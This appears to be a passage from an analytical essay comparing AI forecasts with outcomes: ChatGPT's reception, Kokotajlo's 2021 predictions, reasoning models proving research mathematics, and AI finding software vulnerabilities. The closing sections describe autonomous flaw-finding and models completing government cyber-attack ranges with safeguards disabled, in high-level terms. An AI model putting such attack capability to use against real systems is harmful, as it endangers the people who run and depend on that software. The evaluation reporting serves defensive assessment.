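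In a second account of the guesses, techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), most employees who answered an internal poll predicted 10,000 to 50,000 users. Unlike in the first account, somebody suggested a million, and colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe different polls. Even if the second is right, one correct guess among many is weak evidence of foresight.

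AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* could trace the figure of one million users only to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but saw no strong reason to doubt it. It found that Pokémon GO had grown faster, but still considered ChatGPT's growth an outlier. OpenAI's staff had underestimated the number of users at least tenfold, even though the product was finished and the launch was only days away. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked at OpenAI, later suggested that this was because people who use these models all day forget how surprising they are to everybody else.

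### A forecast from August 2021

The best-known forecast of this period came 15 months before ChatGPT. In *What 2026 looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI, aiming to make each year the most plausible continuation of the one before. In the entry for 2022, companies fine-tune giant transformers to answer questions or to chat. The chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic", and people are willing to pay for them.

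| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Enormous public excitement about AI | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue that repays training costs in about a year | Right |
| 2024 | A chip battle between the US and China, with export controls | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | Fading excitement and an easing chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 to 2026 | Powerful AI propaganda and an internet split into political territories | Mostly wrong |
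| 2025 | AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Came in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
| 2025 | A shift from bigger models to models that run for longer before answering | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants that do serious economic work | Right |

The outcomes in the table are based on two reviews and an article. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) split the forecast's first three years into 35 predictions and graded each one.

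| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The review's own totals for the last two columns are each too low by one.) The share of correct predictions falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected when each year's predictions build on the last. One of the correct predictions that most impressed the reviewer was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations.

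These scores deserve some caution, because a single reviewer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions, such as "The hype is building", are too vague to be easily proved wrong. Selection is also a problem. People went back to this essay because it had done well, and nobody has scored a random sample of AI forecasts from 2021 in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" but then lists several things he got wrong.

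The essay still does well on ChatGPT. It predicts that combining a giant pretrained transformer with fine-tuning would produce an engaging chatbot, and it gives the year. Scherer and Behnke had proposed a combination before AlexNet but given no date for it. Kokotajlo also expected great public excitement by 2023, more than OpenAI's staff seem to have expected in the week of the launch.

Kokotajlo was less accurate about how useful the chatbots would be. In his story, the chatbots of 2022 "aren't particularly useful for anything super important", but Schulman's team had quickly found that theirs was good at helping with code. Kokotajlo also didn't mention learning from human comparisons. A day after publishing the story in 2021, he acknowledged that chatbots were not new, adding that China alone already had 10 million active users.

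Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his method was to ask what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. A model that predicts text well can learn to write it, which makes a chatbot. The chatbot can then write notes to itself before answering, and after that it can search the web and work with other copies of itself. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

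His account of the Diplomacy prediction shows that a forecaster can identify the right ingredients but be wrong about how they will be used. He correctly expected companies to combine language models with the methods behind game-playing AI, but he thought they would train the models on games. They used problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead. He told Collier that he had not considered how expensive it is for a language model to process video games, or how little extra revenue this would bring in. A rough calculation in 2021 might have corrected the mistake.

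### Whether a chatbot could have come in 2018

Schulman has since suggested that the overhang was much longer than a few months. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he said that with full hindsight a few people could probably have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. He gave the example of nanoGPT, a program written by one person that trains small GPT-style models on one machine.

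The hardware can be checked with simple arithmetic. Nvidia's V100 chip, on sale since 2017, does at most about 1.25 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second. Large training runs achieve only part of the maximum, so assume 30%. On 1,000 of these chips, GPT-3's training would have taken

3.15 × 10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.30) = 8.4 × 10^6 seconds, or 97 days.

The chips of 2018 could have trained GPT-3 in a little over three months, using 2.3 million chip-hours. Gwern's estimate of $5 million puts the cost at about $2 per chip-hour. A few people could have run the project, but only with a rich backer and many machines.

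The calculation also leaves out much of the work. It assumes that the first attempt succeeds, with no money spent on failed runs or on finding good settings, and that software exists to keep 1,000 chips busy on one model. AlexNet was small enough to split across two graphics cards in 2012, but general tools for dividing very large models among many chips only began to appear around 2018. The calculation also omits the work of filtering the web text and hiring the labellers. Nor does it account for the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was also trained on a lot of code and whose training compute OpenAI has never published.

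Hindsight would have saved compute as well. A team that knew the later results would have trained a smaller model on more text, and would have known how much human comparisons can do for it. Take the 1.3-billion-parameter model that labellers preferred to GPT-3. Before the human training, it had read the same 300 billion tokens as its larger relative, so it needed only 1.3 ÷ 175 of the compute:

97 days × 1,000 chips × 1.3 ÷ 175 = 720 chip-days, or 90 days on a machine with eight chips.

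The method for training models on human comparisons was public from 2017, and labellers could have supplied the comparisons. Labellers also had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because GPT-3's customers rarely submitted instructions. A small team with one good machine could therefore probably have built a simple assistant in 2018, and people might have preferred it to GPT-3, released in 2020. It would have known far less than GPT-3.5 and made more mistakes, so this supports only a weaker version of Schulman's claim.

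"With full hindsight" is also a demanding condition. Schulman was at OpenAI throughout those years and had helped to invent the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. Yet he told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him in 2019, and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. The overhang is about four years if the imaginary team knows everything that researchers have learned since, but less than nine months if it knows only what OpenAI had published by March 2022.

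## Reasoning models and the mathematics of 2026

The first ChatGPT usually started answering immediately, and it often got long calculations wrong. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words, so it can try an approach, spot a mistake and start again. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

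### How a model learns to reason

The training uses problems whose answers a computer can check. One example is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, not the 53 that results from counting those 6 twice.

The best-documented version of the training is that of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It would handle this problem as follows:

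1. The model writes 16 solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Suppose 4 of them end in 47 and the other 12 mostly in 53.
2. A short program compares each final answer with 47 and gives a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The computer compares each reward with the group's average: A = (r − average) ÷ standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one.
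4. Training changes the weights to make the text of the correct solutions more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

The figure of 16 comes from Stanford lecture slides (2026). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the computer checks programming solutions by running the code instead of comparing answers, and solutions in the required format also earn a reward for that. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as looking for an overlap or testing a small case, become more common without anyone having to demonstrate them. The check is crude, though, because a solution with two errors that cancel out also earns full marks.

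The loop works only if the model sometimes succeeds. When all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

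The same method can therefore look nearly useless on a weak model and work very well on a strong one.

### The ingredients

| Ingredient | Public by | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and its library, Mathlib | 2013 and 2017 | Proofs a computer can check |
| Reinforcement learning with search in Go | 2017 | Evidence that practice and thinking time both pay |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | March 2021 | Thousands of problems with known answers |
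| Trained answer checkers | October 2021 | A way to pick the best of many solutions |
| Step-by-step prompting | January 2022 | Working written out before the answer |
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | March 2022 | A loop that needs little human-written working |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A model that succeeds often enough to learn |

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second network to check a model's answers. The model wrote 100 solutions to each school math problem and the checker picked the most promising one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then showed that large models do much better at multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt include the working.

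In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues came closest to the full loop with a method called STaR. Their model wrote solutions, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. But the model had only 6 billion parameters, and after this training it still solved only about 11% of a set of primary-school word problems. A reader could easily have concluded that the idea was clever but had little effect.

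A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, but a computer can check it if it is written in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft. The proof must state every step formally, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of logic. New proofs can build on the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

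Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by reinforcement from its own attempts at proofs, which Lean checked automatically. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That met the silver-medal standard, although people had translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took days. A version of the combination had worked in public two months before o1. Within minutes of the first message about o1 on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute, a researcher in automated proving, called the approach "very reminiscent" of what worked for formal proofs (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*).

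### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o was the company's main model before o1. The AIME is an exam for the strongest American high-school students, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 13.4 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 |
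| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 |

The second row shows that 64 attempts by GPT-4o added just 4 points to its score. If o1 did better only because it used more computation per question, those attempts should have closed much of the gap. Training had taught o1 to make use of the extra computation. OpenAI also published graphs in which o1's AIME score rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both in training and at answer time.

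On MATH, o1 had a stronger rival than GPT-4o. In May 2024 Google had reported that a version of its Gemini model specialised in mathematics scored 80.6%, or 91.1% when it picked the best of 256 solutions. o1's score was a modest step up from that, but no general model had done so well before, on MATH or on harder exams.

OpenAI did not publish its method for building o1, and outsiders disagreed about how the system worked. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described it as searching through possible answers while responding to the user. *o1: A Technical Primer* held instead that it used no explicit search and had learned to explore within its written reasoning.

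DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that the simpler recipe was enough. R1-Zero started from the company's pretrained model V3 and went straight into the loop, without human-written solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished R1 the company added thousands of readable examples and more rounds of training, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. R1 scored about 80%. DeepSeek later put the training that turned V3 into R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3 itself:

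147,000 ÷ 2,800,000 = 5%.

A laboratory that already had a strong model could thus add the new ability for a small fraction of what the model had cost. If GPT-4 was strong enough to start from, the overhang lasted about 18 months, from March 2023 to September 2024. That estimate may be too long, because DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach would work, and nobody knew that in 2023.

### Who proposed it beforehand

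Gains from computation at answer time had a clear precedent in games. In 2021, Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and computation during play for the board game Hex. He found that a program with ten times as much training could match a rival that used about 15 times as much computation per game. This is a component flag because it didn't cover language. Kokotajlo's 2021 story dated the shift to longer-running models to 2025, a few months too late.

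By 2023 people at the leading laboratories were openly describing the combination. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *Wired* in June that the company's next model would combine the techniques of its Go programs with a large language model to improve planning and problem-solving. In July Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs, announced on social media that he was joining OpenAI to look for a general version of these methods. Brown estimated that letting AlphaGo Zero think before each move improved its play as much as 100,000 times more training would. He wrote that answers might cost 1,000 times more, but that people would pay that for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

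This is the most striking combination flag in the cases so far. Brown named the ingredients, suggested a size for the effect and identified an ability that arrived three years later. But the flag was conditional, because Brown did not say that a general version existed or when one would.

Two later texts were more specific about the method. After a leak in November 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q*, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects guessed that it involved searching through chains of reasoning, scoring each step and training on the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its errors, so that it could use millions of words of reasoning. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have drawn partly on inside knowledge. But both texts were public, and an outsider who read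 them would have known what to watch for.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the combination had been a "holy grail" for many laboratories. This is a retrospective claim, but the texts from 2023 support it.

### Forecasts for MATH and the Olympiad

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on several AI tests, including MATH. The best model until then had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that he was surprised their forecasts were so high.

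On June 30, 2022, Google announced that Minerva, a language model trained on extra mathematical text, had scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected 52% in June 2025, so they were almost exactly three years too slow. The Stanford slides show that Minerva scored 33.6% with single answers, already far above the forecast for that date, and gained the rest by writing many solutions and taking the most common answer. Step-by-step prompting had appeared five months after the contest, so a forecaster extending the old trend could not have included it. By September 2024, nine months before the forecast date, o1 had reached 94.8%.

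The Olympiad forecast came from a dispute between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, who expects AI progress to be fairly continuous, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects more abrupt jumps. In early 2022 they recorded their probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so. Google's model scored 35 of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

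A common way to score such a pair is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that each gave to what happened. At 8% and 16%,

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits. One bit from one event is weak evidence about whose general view is right, and Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano did better with his forecast of less than 4% that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, since both 2025 models solved five problems and failed on the sixth.

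Forecasters had nearly caught up by then. In early July 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a publicly available language model to win a gold medal in January 2026, according to the related questions listed beside *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The models that won gold in July were not yet public, so the estimate was roughly right.

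### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, whereas research problems may have no solution that anyone can reach. AI went from solving the first kind to solving the second in about a year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model to May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane. In August the company published ten more results, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. This is one of the seven Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and only one of them had been solved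 before.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Counts differ, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 372 problems out of 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those it tried. Each of the 372 took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation. If the failures cost as much, the price per result was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

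One of the October results was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. For n = 1 trillion, that is an error of around a million. The weak form allows larger errors. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought even this was "complete science fiction".

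Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas that had both appeared in a simpler setting, and steering the work towards the right version of that setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" its human partner. The letter's timeline runs from one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October to 16 November, so a key ingredient was public and only 41 days old by then.

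Lean made it possible to trust the result. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) puts the argument at more than 250,000 pages if written in ordinary mathematics, which would take a mathematician 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers confirmed them in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code runs, the theorem it proves is that statement, and several independent programs accept every step. The first was easy because experts had already added the statement to Mathlib. Years of unpaid work on Mathlib, a library for human mathematicians, were therefore an ingredient of this AI result.

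A Lean check doesn't show why a theorem is true, and it covers only what is written in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues, whose work Torres describes, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the company's written proof. But the checks have been reliable so far. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had been withdrawn, while several without one had.

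*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest measure of the change. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The rate therefore rose about 70-fold. Mentions are an imperfect guide to importance, but ranking by them avoids counting only the problems that AI happened to solve. Counterexamples, which can be easier than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

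### What forecasters and mathematicians expected

When o1 came out, the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). That was a fair description, and Tao noted that earlier models had been worse. The critic Gary Marcus went further that month and rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

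In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026. Besiroglu deserves credit for making a dated forecast and betting money on it.

Most numerical forecasts were much too slow:

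| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | An AI working alone solves a Millennium Problem and the proof appears in a journal: December 2033 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, September 2026 |
| November 2025 | AI solves or greatly helps to solve a Millennium Problem: 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 | The same |
| June 2026 | The January 2025 question again: December 2035 | The same |
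| July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved: 2040s | November 2026 |
| October 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of it: perhaps 2050 | November 2026 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved: 2035 | Days later |

The November 2025 forecasts are medians from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveyed 339 experts. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter gave at least even odds by 2030. The guess of 2050 is Tao's, and the rest come from Metaculus.

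The first and third rows come from the Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Between January 2025 and June 2026, its median forecast date became two years later, even though AI went from school exams to research in that time. Only 14 people had answered by the first date and 17 by the second, so the change may mean little. Mowshowitz also says that many Metaculus users rarely update their answers. But paid and practised forecasters did no better. Williams reports that even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

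Some people did expect it. A pseudonymous commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet another reader a penny that the hypothesis would be resolved by the end of 2027, and said so as soon as it was. But on a blog with thousands of comments, luck would produce about one such winner. Aaronson's own judgement is more useful, because anyone who had followed the October results could have reasoned the same way. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody could be sure any more, because the weak form had already been proved.

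### A new method or more of the old ones

The published evidence suggests that the jump of 2024 came from a new combination of old methods. STaR had the loop in 2022, and R1 added a much stronger starting model, a better way to learn from failures and far more practice. A study by Yang Yue and colleagues in April 2025 suggested that the loop adds little ability. With hundreds of attempts per problem, the pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement, which did better only with few attempts. This would mean that the training mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. However, the study used fairly small models and short training, and its conclusion is hard to extend to problems that no human had solved.

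The research results of 2026 are harder to explain. More computation at answer time can't fully explain them, since Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription's computing, while OpenAI had used some 10,000 copies of a model working together for an earlier result. Besides working for longer, the October model must therefore have been better. The improvement could have come from larger pretraining, more practice on checkable problems, training on Lean proofs, or a method unknown outside the company.

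OpenAI has not said which. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to "an internal frontier model". The company published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. It has hidden the full working of its reasoning models since o1, and says it does so partly for competitive advantage. When OpenAI announced the ten results of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Anthropic has been no more open about the unreleased Claude model that Alpöge used.

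The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also combines the work of the model and a specialist. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarises. Anthropic could test how much this guidance mattered by giving the same model only the problem and the October results. Either company could test whether the training method was new by applying the published 2025 recipe to its 2026 pretrained model and counting how many of the problems the resulting model solves, but outsiders can't run either test.

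## AI that finds software flaws, 2016 to 2026

A computer can check many security flaws automatically, much as Lean checks a proof. Suppose a program reserves space in memory for a name of 20 letters but never checks how many the user types. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory and may crash the program. A mistake like this is a vulnerability if an outsider could use it to read private files or take over the machine. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability in this way, and a zero-day is a vulnerability the software's developers don't know about yet.

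Finding a vulnerability helps both developers who want to fix it and attackers who want to exploit it. The fix, called a patch, protects only the machines that install it, so attackers can often keep using a flaw long after its discovery. But developers can search their own code before they release it, so much depends on whether they or attackers get a better search tool first.

Between 2024 and 2026, AI became a tool for finding software flaws. Because this dangerous capability has arrived, we can compare the warnings with what happened and see what people did about them.

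### The ingredients

Automated testing is the oldest ingredient. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that fuzzing, which means feeding random characters to programs, had crashed between a quarter and a third of the common Unix programs they tested.

Purely random tests rarely find a flaw that needs a particular input. If a program goes wrong only when a file starts with one specific sequence of four bytes, there are 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possibilities, and a computer that runs 1,000 tests a second needs about 50 days on average to find the right one. Newer tools, such as American Fuzzy Lop from 2013, record which parts of the program each test reaches and build on the tests that reach new parts. If the program checks the four bytes one after another, the tool can get them right one at a time, in about 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, which takes about one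 second. But even these tools may never try the unusual combination of circumstances that some flaws depend on, and somebody who can read the code has a better chance of spotting those flaws.

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines found, exploited and patched flaws in specially written programs without human help. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with a logical analysis of which inputs lead to which parts of a program. Later that week it competed against human teams and came last. The DARPA programs ran on a much simplified operating system, so the result was weak evidence of how the machines would perform on ordinary software.

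| Ingredient | Public by | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 1990 | Automatic tests, with a crash as the sign of success |
| Fully automatic find-and-patch systems | August 2016 | Evidence that the whole process can run without people |
| Models that write code | 2021 | Some understanding of what a program is meant to do |
| Agent software | 2022 to 2023 | A way for the model to run tools and read the results |
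| Long working memory | February 2024 | Room for tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | September 2024 | Practice at long attempts and at correcting mistakes |

Agent software passes a model's commands to other programs and returns their output to the model. The model can then guess where a flaw might be, run a test, read the error message and revise its guess. These steps involve a lot of text, and GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time. In February 2024 Google announced a model that could process a million.

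### From one real flaw to thousands

DARPA announced a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2023. Teams had to build systems that used AI to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs, including some the organisers had planted. The semifinal figures come from DARPA (2024) and the rest from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
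|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The final was also larger, with 28 collections of code instead of 5 and 54 million lines in all. A successful result, such as a patch or a demonstration of a flaw, cost about $152. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C.

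DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, credited the teams with combining language models and traditional program analysis in a new way, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The finalists' budget fits that description, since language models accounted for only $82,000 (23%) of the $359,000 they spent on computing. The models were also cheap for the teams because Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had each given them more than $1 million in credits, Axios reported.

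The one real flaw from the semifinal was in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. Its discovery prompted Google's security researchers to try their own agent, Big Sleep, on the same program. In November 2024 they announced that Big Sleep had found a different flaw in SQLite, which an attacker might have been able to exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it had reached an official release. The researchers could not find it again by fuzzing with 150 hours of processor time. By August 2025 Big Sleep had found 20 more flaws in open-source programs.

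The DARPA semifinal took place a month before OpenAI released o1, so a language model could help find a real vulnerability without the last ingredient in the table. But the early finds were few. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the flaw.

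Each team in the DARPA final had a few hours of computing and a fixed set of programs, while Anthropic could choose its targets and budget, so these numbers are not a fair measure of progress since then. Still, the difference in conditions does not easily explain so large a change, from 18 real flaws to thousands in eight months.

Mythos Preview was a general model, and Anthropic calls its strength in security a direct result of its skill with code. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, took a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute sees the ability to attack computers as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. Anyone trying to foresee this ability would have needed to follow general models, not only those built for hacking.

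### Tests that models outgrew

The AI Security Institute has tested models on security tasks since 2023. The easier tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved such puzzles 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

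A harder test is the cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The institute's first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second range, which the earlier version could not. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

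The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

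The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the public could not simply do the same. But GPT-6 Astra had been on general release for three months when the result was published on 1 December. A test that takes five months to build can be out of date by the time its results are published.

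### What people had predicted

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on threats that were already possible or plausible within five years. In one scenario, attackers would use AI to find new vulnerabilities faster and write code to exploit them. The researchers correctly anticipated this ability eight years before Mythos Preview, but they expected it to come from learning the patterns of past vulnerabilities. It came mostly from models that had learned to program in general. The warning was also somewhat early, since the five years ended in early 2023, about 18 months before the find in SQLite.

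DARPA came closest to flagging the combination of ingredients in advance. In August 2023 it announced a contest, with the final two years later, and so bet publicly that language models joined to existing security tools would be able to find and repair flaws in real software. An outsider who read the announcement would have known which combination to watch. But a contest is a weaker commitment than a forecast, because DARPA funds many ideas that it expects to fail.

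OpenAI's safety framework also listed cybersecurity among the risks to track and set thresholds for dangerous ability, but it didn't say when a model would reach them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the framework to December 2023. OpenAI was more specific in December 2025, when it warned that its next models might reach High, the second-highest level. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of the company's models on security puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High.

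Trend lines allow a comparison of dates. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the measure is how long a task takes a human expert if a model can do it 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. To get from there to eight hours, or 480 minutes, takes

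log₂(480 ÷ 16) = 4.9 doublings,

which is 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

| Basis for the expectation | Ability | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 report | AI speeds up the discovery of flaws | Plausible by early 2023 | August 2024 (one flaw) to April 2026 (thousands) |
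| Doubling every 8 months | Eight-hour tasks | About the start of 2029 | Spring 2026 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | Eight-hour tasks | About August 2027 | Spring 2026 |
| Benchmark trend since early 2025 | Mythos Preview's average score | About November 2026 | April 2026 |

The two middle rows are rough. Six tasks is a very small sample, most of the human times in the suite are experts' guesses, and the institute said its curve was not a prediction. The last row is more reliable because it combines about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, found Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 only 2 to 3 months ahead. By that measure the jump was modest, and a forecaster who had followed the benchmarks would have been wrong by only months.

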